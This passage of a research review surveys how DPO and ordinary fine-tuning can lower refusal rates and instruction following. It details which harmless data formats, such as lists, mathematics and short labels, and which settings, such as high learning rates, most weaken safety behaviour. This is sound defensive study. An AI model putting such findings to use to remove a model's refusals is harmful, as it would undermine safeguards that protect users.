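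Their explanation starts from how a model scores words. The model represents the prompt as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the prompt's, and words with higher scores are more probable. If training changes only the prompt's vector, DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

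Suppose "No" has the vector $(-1, 0)$, "Never" has $(-1.2, -1)$ and "Yes" has $(1, 0.2)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0.2, 1)$. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by $-0.2$, "Never" by $-1.24$ and "Yes" by $+0.4$. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because the first coordinate, which separates agreement from disagreement, mostly cancels when one word of disagreement is subtracted from another.

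For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score, short for centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \lVert S^+\rVert^2.$$

$S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the vectors that the model produces at each position in the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen one. To test this, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

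They then tried to make two moderately safe assistants, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in a set drawn from SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as better than answers, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type. Although the labels favoured refusing, DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

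In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and answers became more probable. Pairs with two answers caused the same problem, and training on either type alone reduced refusals.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one answer. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response to the loss also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise finds little decline in the probability of chosen responses when the loss includes such a term, but does not test training without it.

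### Later evidence on likelihood displacement

Many other researchers have seen the probability of chosen responses fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven works that report a fall for both responses. One cause is the loss's use of logarithms, which, as Cho and colleagues point out, gives the rejected response a disproportionate effect. Halving a response's probability always lowers its log-probability by 0.69, and training can halve the rejected response's probability repeatedly. If the chosen response already has a probability of 0.5, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.69.

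Displacement does not always reduce refusals. In *Suan* (2026), DPO and a variant for safety data called SafeDPO greatly lowered the probability of chosen responses in Gemma-2. Across the models tested, both methods still had some of the best harmlessness scores, but they also made the models refuse too many safe requests.

The squeezing effect, described by Ren and Sutherland, may explain the difference. They found that when DPO pushes down a rejected response, much of the lost probability goes to whichever token is already most probable. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a gradient step of size 1 on their scores, directed against the least probable token, changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the middle token belongs to the chosen response, that response becomes less probable even though training pushed against a different one.

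If a model usually refuses unsafe requests, training it against a harmful answer should make refusal more common, because refusal is already its most probable kind of reply. This should hold even if the exact refusal in the dataset becomes less probable. In most of the pairs in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, however, the rejected response was itself one of the model's usual refusals, so training made refusal less probable and some of the lost probability went to answers.

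Making an acceptable response less likely can do more harm when few others are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning. If a refusal becomes less likely, another refusal can harmlessly take its place. But a mathematics problem usually has one correct result, so the probability that a correct solution loses can easily go to a wrong one.

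## Experiments in which harmless data weakens safety behaviour

In the best-known experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests by 10 to 30 percentage points, and fine-tuning on only a hundred lists or mathematics problems sometimes raised it more than using a whole dataset. Other harmless datasets have had almost no effect. Researchers have attributed the weakened safety behaviour to the format of the answers, their similarity to the original safety data, and poorly chosen training settings, and there is some evidence for each explanation.

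### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first circulated in 2023. They fine-tuned two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly. They also attached an image encoder to Llama and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after training. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmful-compliance rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

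| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rate differs between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Llama's training followed Meta's recommended settings, so a careful developer would have got these results at the time. The damage varied between categories of harm, which suggests that the original safety training had covered some of them better than others.

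Qi and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning settings for Alpaca. A higher learning rate and smaller batches made the damage to safety worse, but extra epochs did not always do so. Later studies of whole training runs have likewise found that harmfulness can rise and then fall. Qi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training or because training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

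### Lists and mathematics

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless examples most weaken a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples for five epochs, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests and again counted only replies with the top harmfulness score, this time assigned by GPT-3.5. By this measure, 0% of the original model's replies were harmful.

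| 100 training examples | Harmful-compliance rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from Dolly | 8.2% | 5.0 |
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Lists, from Alpaca | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random, from GSM8K | 41.0% | 17.5 |
| Random, from Alpaca, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Mathematics, from Alpaca | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% | 3.0 |

Rewriting the answers in a different layout raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same, so the topic of the data can't explain the increase.

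He and colleagues had found the two formats by ranking examples by their similarity to harmful ones, as measured inside the model. The 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples, all of them lists, gave a rate of 71.0%, slightly above the rate for openly harmful data. The difference depends on the judge, however, as phrase matching gave nearly equal rates for the two sets, 94.6% and 95.3%. The same Alpaca examples also weakened safety more than random ones did in three other assistants, including Llama-3-8B, where the rate was 57.0% compared with 25.9%.

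To explain why lists resemble harmful answers, He and colleagues compare the directions in which different kinds of example push the weights. The gradients of harmful examples had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of lists, 0.01 with those of GSM8K examples, and −0.04 on average with those of random examples. These numbers are small, but random samples differed from one another by only about 0.003. In terms of the kernel described earlier, a training step on a list slightly raises the probability of harmful answers, while a step on a typical example slightly lowers it. The opening words may be responsible, because harmful instructions often begin as a numbered list, and a model that has learned to start with "1." is already past the point where it would have apologised and declined.

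The measure was unreliable. When He and colleagues ranked GSM8K problems by how the model represented them, the hundred ranked most dangerous gave a rate of 18.3%, while the hundred ranked safest gave 47.3%. Ranking by gradients worked better on GSM8K, with rates of 53.4% for the top hundred and 19.4% for the bottom hundred. The bottom hundred may also have taught the model less mathematics. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with them and to 21.0% with the top hundred, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

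### Later results

Most later work agrees that harmless data can weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues found that all the open models they tested became more compliant, and also examined what the models wrote when they complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's replies became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. Llama complied more often, but its replies were hardly more toxic.

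Training on harmless lists also weakened safety in a later experiment. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained their own Llama-2-7B assistant, which initially gave harmful replies to 3.3% of test requests. This rose to 69.7% after further training on 100 harmless list questions, and to 64.0% when they used 100 harmful examples instead.

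However, in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest damage from the ordinary harmless data they tested. They also report that content moderation flagged some examples in datasets that other researchers had used as harmless, so a little of the damage in earlier studies may have come from those examples.

### Examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, from April 2026, reports a simpler way of predicting which examples do damage. For each training example, the researchers calculated the size of the gradient at the starting model,

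$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta_0)\rVert_2,$$

which indicates how strongly that example would change the weights if training began with it. They took 15,000 Dolly examples and selected 3,000 in three ways: those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, and a random sample. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each selection for three epochs with the same settings. Llama Guard 3 then judged the replies to 520 harmful requests.

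| Model and selection | Harmful-compliance rate | VISAGE | KL divergence from base model | KL divergence from tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 2.1% | 78.5 | – | – |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, middling gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama, before training | 3.2% | 67.7 | – | – |
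| Llama, largest gradients | 15.1% | 48.9 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama, random | 9.8% | 52.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama, middling gradients | 4.9% | 59.3 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Both models lost the most safety when fine-tuned on examples with the largest gradients and the least with middling ones. The study reports no spread for these runs. Fraser and colleagues saw two seeds differ by nine points, so the gap of five or six points between the largest gradients and random selection could partly be chance. The gap of 10 to 13 points between the largest and middling gradients is more convincing.

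A longer experiment with three seeds supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another, and averaged the harmful-compliance rate over the four stages. For Qwen-2.5, the average was 31.1% with random examples and 10.2% with examples that had medium-sized gradients. The corresponding averages were 31.9% and 18.3% for Llama, and 11.8% and 6.0% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Examples with the smallest gradients gave even lower averages of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but the models then scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the training tasks.

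In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers in the group with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest gradients. Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the large-gradient group, about twice their share of Dolly as a whole. The average loss per token in this group was 5.23, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for each target token. In the small-gradient group, the loss was 1.67, a probability of about 19%. An instruction-tuned model that would have answered in a paragraph gives a bare label very little probability.

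Short answers would have larger gradients even if their words were no more surprising. If an example's loss is an average over its tokens, and the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the size of the averaged gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. An 11.5-token answer would then have a gradient $\sqrt{201.7/11.5}$, or about 4.2, times as large as a 201.7-token answer. The measured ratio was 12.4, so length could explain a good part of the difference, and the improbable wording presumably explains the rest. He et al. had found the same effect two years earlier, when raw gradients made their ranking favour short responses, and they corrected for gradient size. That correction may be one reason their damaging examples were lists while the 2026 study's were labels.

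### A return to the base model or a clash of format

The gradient study interprets its results as elasticity at the level of single examples. On this view, an example has a large gradient if instruction tuning moved the model away from its pretrained behaviour on that example, and training on it moves the model back towards that behaviour. The KL divergences fit this account. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to their base models and further from their tuned starting points than training on examples with middling gradients did.

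The shift towards the base model was small, though, especially for Qwen, where the divergence was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.15 with random ones. The study also doesn't report the divergence between the base model and the tuned model before training, so we can tell which fine-tuned model ended nearer the base model, but not how far any of them moved towards it. A clash of format would also produce the same pattern. People wrote the Dolly answers, and a base model has learned to imitate human text, so a model that learns to answer in Dolly's style will probably resemble its base model more, whatever happens to its refusals.

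The researchers also tested more directly whether large-gradient examples move the model back towards the base model. They compared each example's gradient with the direction from the tuned weights to the base model's weights, using only the 1,000 weights that tuning had changed most in each part of the network. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for medium-gradient ones. This result is hard to interpret because training moves weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so by the paper's definition a positive similarity means that training moves these weights away from the base model. The published figures may have the opposite sign from the definition, but as they stand they don't support a return to the base model. The differences were also small, varied between parts of the network in Llama, and disappeared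 in the middle layers of both models. The paper gives the size of the Qwen model as 7B in one place and 1.5B in another.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that they drifted increasingly in directions associated with dangerous answers, with no corresponding change in the directions associated with safe answers. This is some evidence that harmless fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training, since one would expect a reversal to change both.

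There is better direct evidence for a clash of format as the explanation. He and colleagues quadrupled the harmful-compliance rate by putting the same answers into list form. The control experiment by Fraser and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation, because training a model on its own answers, which matched its usual style, did little damage. Neither experiment used the short answers from the gradient study. A direct test would be to rewrite those answers as full paragraphs with the same content and see whether the damage goes away.

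The effect may also be overstated because the judge, Llama Guard 3, tends to label very short replies unsafe. A model trained on 3,000 terse answers is likely to answer harmful requests tersely too, so some of the 18.4% may be replies that gave no actual help.

The researchers reject the idea that large steps are the whole problem, because gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update's gradient, hardly helped. The best setting lowered Qwen's average harmful-compliance rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. This is stronger evidence that clipping doesn't fix the problem than that step size doesn't cause it. Their optimizer, AdamW, already divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all the gradients by a similar factor changes the steps very little. Clipping also leaves the direction of a batch's gradient unchanged, and examples with large gradients still dominate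 that direction.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Instruction tuning produces long, explanatory replies, so training on labels does reverse part of its effect. It remains unproven whether these examples reverse safety training specifically, or only a style of writing whose loss affects refusals through shared weights.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless requests it would previously have refused can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. This happened much less when a narrow rule was enough to fit the training data.

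### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues look for the cause in the earlier safety training. They argue that if its examples resemble the later task data, the model's refusals depend on a narrow region that the new training then overwrites. Hsiung and colleagues built their own assistants from base models because commercial developers rarely publish their safety data. They trained these assistants on 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of safe replies to harmful prompts, choosing prompts that were the most similar to the later task data, the least similar, or random. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations at the end of each response.

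The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning on one of two harmless datasets, Alpaca or SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries).

| Model and task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
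| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

Dissimilar safety data produced the safer model in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 10.3 points. The advantage persisted when the researchers added safety examples to the 7B model's fine-tuning data. In one of those runs, 27.7% of replies were harmful with similar safety data and 17.3% with dissimilar data. A developer who knows the intended task could use this finding to choose dissimilar safety data.

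Similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data does not explain most of the damage that harmless data do. The 7B model with 5,000 safety examples gave about 7% harmful replies before fine-tuning and 35.7% to 44.7% afterwards, so the rate rose by about 30 points even with the least similar safety data. The amount of safety data mattered about as much as its similarity. With the full, unselected set of roughly 7,700 examples, the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any selected set of 5,000.

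In three of the eight rows, all with Alpaca, random safety data did worse than the most similar data, which the theory does not predict. The test has only about 300 requests, so a gap of 3 percentage points is about nine replies. The 13B models with similar safety data were also less safe before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, they averaged 16.7% harmful replies at that stage, compared with 10.3% for the models with dissimilar data. Subtracting these starting levels shrinks the advantage of dissimilar data for SAMSum and eliminates it for Alpaca with 5,000 examples.

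In the trade-off theory of Chen and colleagues, shared prompts do harm only if their answers differ. This suggests why similar prompts could weaken safety training when the answers conflict, but should do no harm, and might even reinforce it, when the answers are compatible. A measure of similarity that ignores whether the answers agree would then be a mediocre guide to the effect on safety.

### Optimization settings

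Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause the loss of safety that researchers have considered unavoidable. They fine-tuned several assistants on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. The table compares ordinary settings with the best they found. The last two columns show scores on a set of complicated but harmless prompts, where higher is better.

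| Model | Harmful compliance, ordinary | Harmful compliance, tuned | Harmless prompts, ordinary | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

These large improvements required no safety data. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, even rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. With Alpaca, better settings lowered Llama's harmful-compliance rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, but also slightly lowered its MT-Bench score.

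To test whether a low learning rate preserves safety only because the model learns less, Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs. At the lower learning rate, extra training reduced the harmful-compliance rate from 15.56% to 8.56%, while conversation scores held steady or improved. At the higher rate, refusals collapsed early and did not recover. The simplest version of the kernel formula does not account for this difference, since under it halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should give about the same result. Large steps and small batches also add random movement to the weights. Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights and found, as Peng and colleagues had, that refusals disappeared abruptly at a noise level that barely affected conversation.

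Qi and colleagues had already found more damage at a higher learning rate, and *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises to a plateau at rates above $5\times10^{-5}$. He and colleagues used exactly that rate for their sets of 100 examples, so a lower rate might have produced smaller effects.

The three tuned models were safer but did worse on the harmless prompts, probably in part because they refused more of them. MT-Bench also doesn't measure whether a model has learned the content of Dolly, since an assistant that barely changed could do well on it. If the researchers picked the best settings using the same safety test, the reported improvement is somewhat overstated. Tuned Llama still gave harmful replies to 48.85% of a harder set of prompts written to get around refusals, compared with 57.50% under ordinary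 settings.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that assistants became less safe when trained on another model's responses to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. None of the learning rates tried, from $2\times10^{-4}$ down to $1\times10^{-5}$, produced a net gain, and neither did training all the weights instead of using LoRA. Models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe. This doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, because training on jailbreak prompts is different from training on Dolly, but it does show that a low learning rate does not always preserve safety.

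Kim and colleagues themselves provide the clearest evidence that the data matter independently of the training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on samples of Orca, a set of instructions with GPT-4's answers, that were about as large as Dolly and Alpaca. The harmful-compliance rate was 0% with 15,000 Orca examples, compared with 15.96% for Dolly, and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 18.46% for Alpaca.

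The similarity explanation also fits Orca poorly. Of the three datasets, Orca was the most similar to a public set of safety examples, which should have made it the most dangerous. Kim and colleagues conclude instead that similarity to safety data may protect a model, but they add that the similarity was tiny (0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly). They also compared Orca with an outside dataset, not with the data Meta had used to train Llama. The format explanation fits Orca better, because GPT-4's long explanations are close to the way an assistant already writes, while many Dolly answers are a few words long.

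### Speech models

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested whether the effect extends to models that accept speech input. These models have an audio encoder, which converts sound into a form that a language model can process. Developers normally freeze the encoder during fine-tuning, so any loss of refusals must come from changes elsewhere. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken questions, then played them harmful requests in a synthetic voice.

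Before training, the models complied with between 0.19% and 7.69% of the standard 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Training on a random quarter, half or three quarters of one dataset raised harmful compliance in 15 of 18 comparisons across the three models and two tests. All three exceptions involved Kimi-Audio. Its AdvBench rate was 4.62% before training and 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69% after training on a quarter, half and three quarters of the data, respectively. These uneven changes suggest that results vary considerably between runs.

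Roh and colleagues then trained on the harmless recordings most similar to harmful ones. With the quarter closest in meaning, Kimi-Audio's rate on AdvBench reached 87.12%. On the other test, SafetyBench, its rate rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

The kind of similarity to harmful requests that most weakened safety differed between models. For Kimi-Audio, it was similarity in what the speaker said. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was similarity in sound, including the speaker's voice and intonation, among the outside measures. Selecting recordings by sound made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, lowering its AdvBench rate from 7.69% before training to between 2.88% and 3.65%, while selecting them by a measure that mixed sound and meaning raised the rate to as much as 24.42%. A developer therefore can't judge a recording's risk by listening to it, because the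 same recording can be close to a harmful request for one model and far from it for another.

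## Experiments in which new training weakens instruction following

Fine-tuning an assistant on new facts can more than halve its score on IFEval, a program-scored test of instruction following, while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Much of the loss occurs because the model applies the short style of its new training answers to other requests. Training on answers the model has just written itself does far less damage. The size of the loss also varies with the model family, training method and learning rate, and in some experiments the model also loses knowledge.

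### New facts and shorter answers

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini separately on two sets of 9,600 questions and answers. One set came from technical documents about energy and engineering. The other came from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models. Each of the six runs went through its data once. The table gives the average change in score over the six runs and the typical length of an answer.

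| Test | Change in score (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | −0.4 | no written answer | no written answer |

SmolLM3's instruction following declined the most. After training on the biomedical set, its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

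The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. One IFEval prompt asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, but the fine-tuned version wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply had the right message, but its capital P broke the lower-case rule that the program checks.

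MMLU required no writing, so a change of style could not directly affect its score. BIG-Bench Hard also suggests that the manner of answering changed. Across 1,620 answers, the number of correct ones fell by 583, and the number in which the scoring program could find no result rose by 625. Readable wrong answers became slightly less common. The results don't show how many of the unreadable answers would have been right in a better format, and some were probably wrong regardless of format. A model works through a mathematics problem partly by writing down steps and continuing from them, so one that cuts its working from 242 words to 42 may get the answer wrong even if it can still produce the right method.

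### What length does not explain

The pass rate on IFEval's format constraints, such as sections, lists or structured data, fell from 90% to 35%, while the rate on length constraints fell only from 59% to 48%, so the short answers were not failing simply because they missed word counts.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-sentence reply can't contain three sections either. Constraints that a short reply could easily meet are more informative. The pass rate for instructions to start or end with a given phrase fell by 77 points, although this category had only 13 instructions per model. The pass rate for instructions about letter case fell by 20 points. Besides giving shorter replies, the models had evidently become worse at following instructions about the form of a reply.

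Answers of normal length also failed more often. Shi and colleagues compared the lengths of new and original answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions that the original models had answered correctly. When a fine-tuned model's answer was about as long as the original, it was still wrong or unreadable 27% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained with the protective method described below. Across 60 models trained in various ways, the failure rate on IFEval was lowest, at 20%, when the length had changed little. It rose to 70% for answers under a quarter of the original length and to 49% for answers more than a quarter longer. Shortening was therefore the most common sign of a broader change from how the original model answered.

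### Replaying the model's own answers

If the damage comes from a changed manner of answering, training that holds the old manner in place should prevent it without blocking the new facts. InstructReplay, the method that gives the paper its name, tests this. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation. Each training step then combines 32 new facts with 32 of these saved answers. The loss is

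$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{D} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the SFT loss on the new facts, $r$ a general instruction, $z$ the original model's answer to it, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The second term asks the new model to keep the original's probabilities for every next token of the saved answers. Its weight $\lambda$ was 0.25.

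The researchers then changed one factor at a time. In the table, "average decline" is the mean drop in score across the five tests, with any gain counted as zero. "Facts learned" is the increase in correct answers about the new facts.

| What the model had to match during training | IFEval change (points) | Average decline (points) | Facts learned (points) | IFEval answer length, share of original |
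|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary SFT) | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 | 11% |
| Original probabilities on the new domain's answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 19% |
| Original probabilities on text it wrote without any prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 62% |
| Published answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 74% |
| Its own answers to general instructions, as plain text | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 82% |
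| Original probabilities on its own answers (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 85% |

The models learned about as many facts with replay as without it, so learning the facts did not require losing instruction following. The replay result is better causal evidence than the correlation with length, but it doesn't isolate length as the cause, because replay preserves every feature of the old answers at once.

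Matching the original model on the new domain's answers helped little. Both parts of the loss act on the same tokens, one pulling towards the new fact and the other towards what the original model would have said. Neither acts directly on other requests, such as one for a letter. This control also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the others, which may have weakened it. Matching on unprompted text is a cleaner comparison because it used exactly as many tokens as InstructReplay, and its average decline was still nearly four times as large.

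The two versions that trained on plain text used the same instructions and loss, and differed mainly in who had written the answers. The published answers did more damage on all five tests. In SmolLM3 they even lowered MMLU scores, by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other. Shi and colleagues suspected the empty reasoning block at the start of many published answers, but removing it did not restore the score. When they combined learning and forgetting in one measure, InstructReplay's advantage over published answers was statistically clear in only two of the six settings.

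The replayed instructions also resembled the tests, since both included instruction following, mathematics and programming. A behaviour missing from the replay set might still weaken, and the researchers did not test refusals. All three models were small, with around 4 billion parameters each.

### Another model's answers, the model's own, and reinforcement learning

Replay adds the model's own answers alongside the new data, but a developer can also change the new data itself. Shi and colleagues had each model rewrite the new factual answers in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. The average decline fell from 28.1 to 11.5 points, though the models learned slightly fewer facts.

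*Retaining by Doing* compares three sources of training answers for the same task. The first was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The second was the assistant itself before training, keeping only its correct answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes new answers as it trains and a program rewards the correct ones. The tasks were instruction following with checkable constraints, MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, each assistant was tested on the other two, on mathematics, and on two sets of safety prompts. The table shows the average drop on these tests, in points, for the two smallest models.

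| Model and training task | SFT on the larger model's answers | SFT on its own earlier answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

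Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss in any row. With Llama-3.1-8B, it also raised Countdown accuracy by 60 points, compared with 26 for SFT, though SFT gained more on instruction following (25 points against 18). The contrast was greatest in ordinary conversation. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers before training, none after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

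Training on a model's own earlier answers reduced the decline in instruction following but not the decline in MMLU scores. In the control by Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, training on a model's own answers did little harm to its refusals. Their model had answered varied general questions, whereas these assistants trained on hundreds or thousands of answers to one kind of task, which can teach a narrow style even when the answers are the model's own. The learning rate for these small models was also high, at twenty times the rate for the larger ones.

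Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in more than its use of on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model in its current state, so the researchers removed its other features one by one. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt, learned less but still forgot little. The researchers then returned to SFT and changed only when the answers were written, with two Qwen models writing new ones for their own training at the start of every epoch. These models were at least about as accurate as those trained with SFT on the larger model's answers, and they forgot little or nothing. The protection against forgetting therefore comes mainly from on-policy data.

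### Why fresh answers conflict less

If the SFT targets are random samples from the model $\pi_\theta$ itself, their pushes cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0.$$

When training keeps only the correct samples, the average gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log P(\text{correct})$, where $P(\text{correct})$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. Training then favours correct answers and changes the style only to the extent that style correlates with correctness.

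Suppose an assistant gives long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time. Two thirds of the long answers and four fifths of the short ones are correct. This means 88% of its correct answers are long, so training on them barely changes its style. A terser model's correct answers might all be short, and training on those would unintentionally teach the assistant to be brief every time.

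The cancellation holds only for samples from the current model. After some training, saved answers come from an older version of the model, and further epochs push the model towards those particular texts. This probably explains why regenerating the answers each epoch worked better than reusing saved ones.

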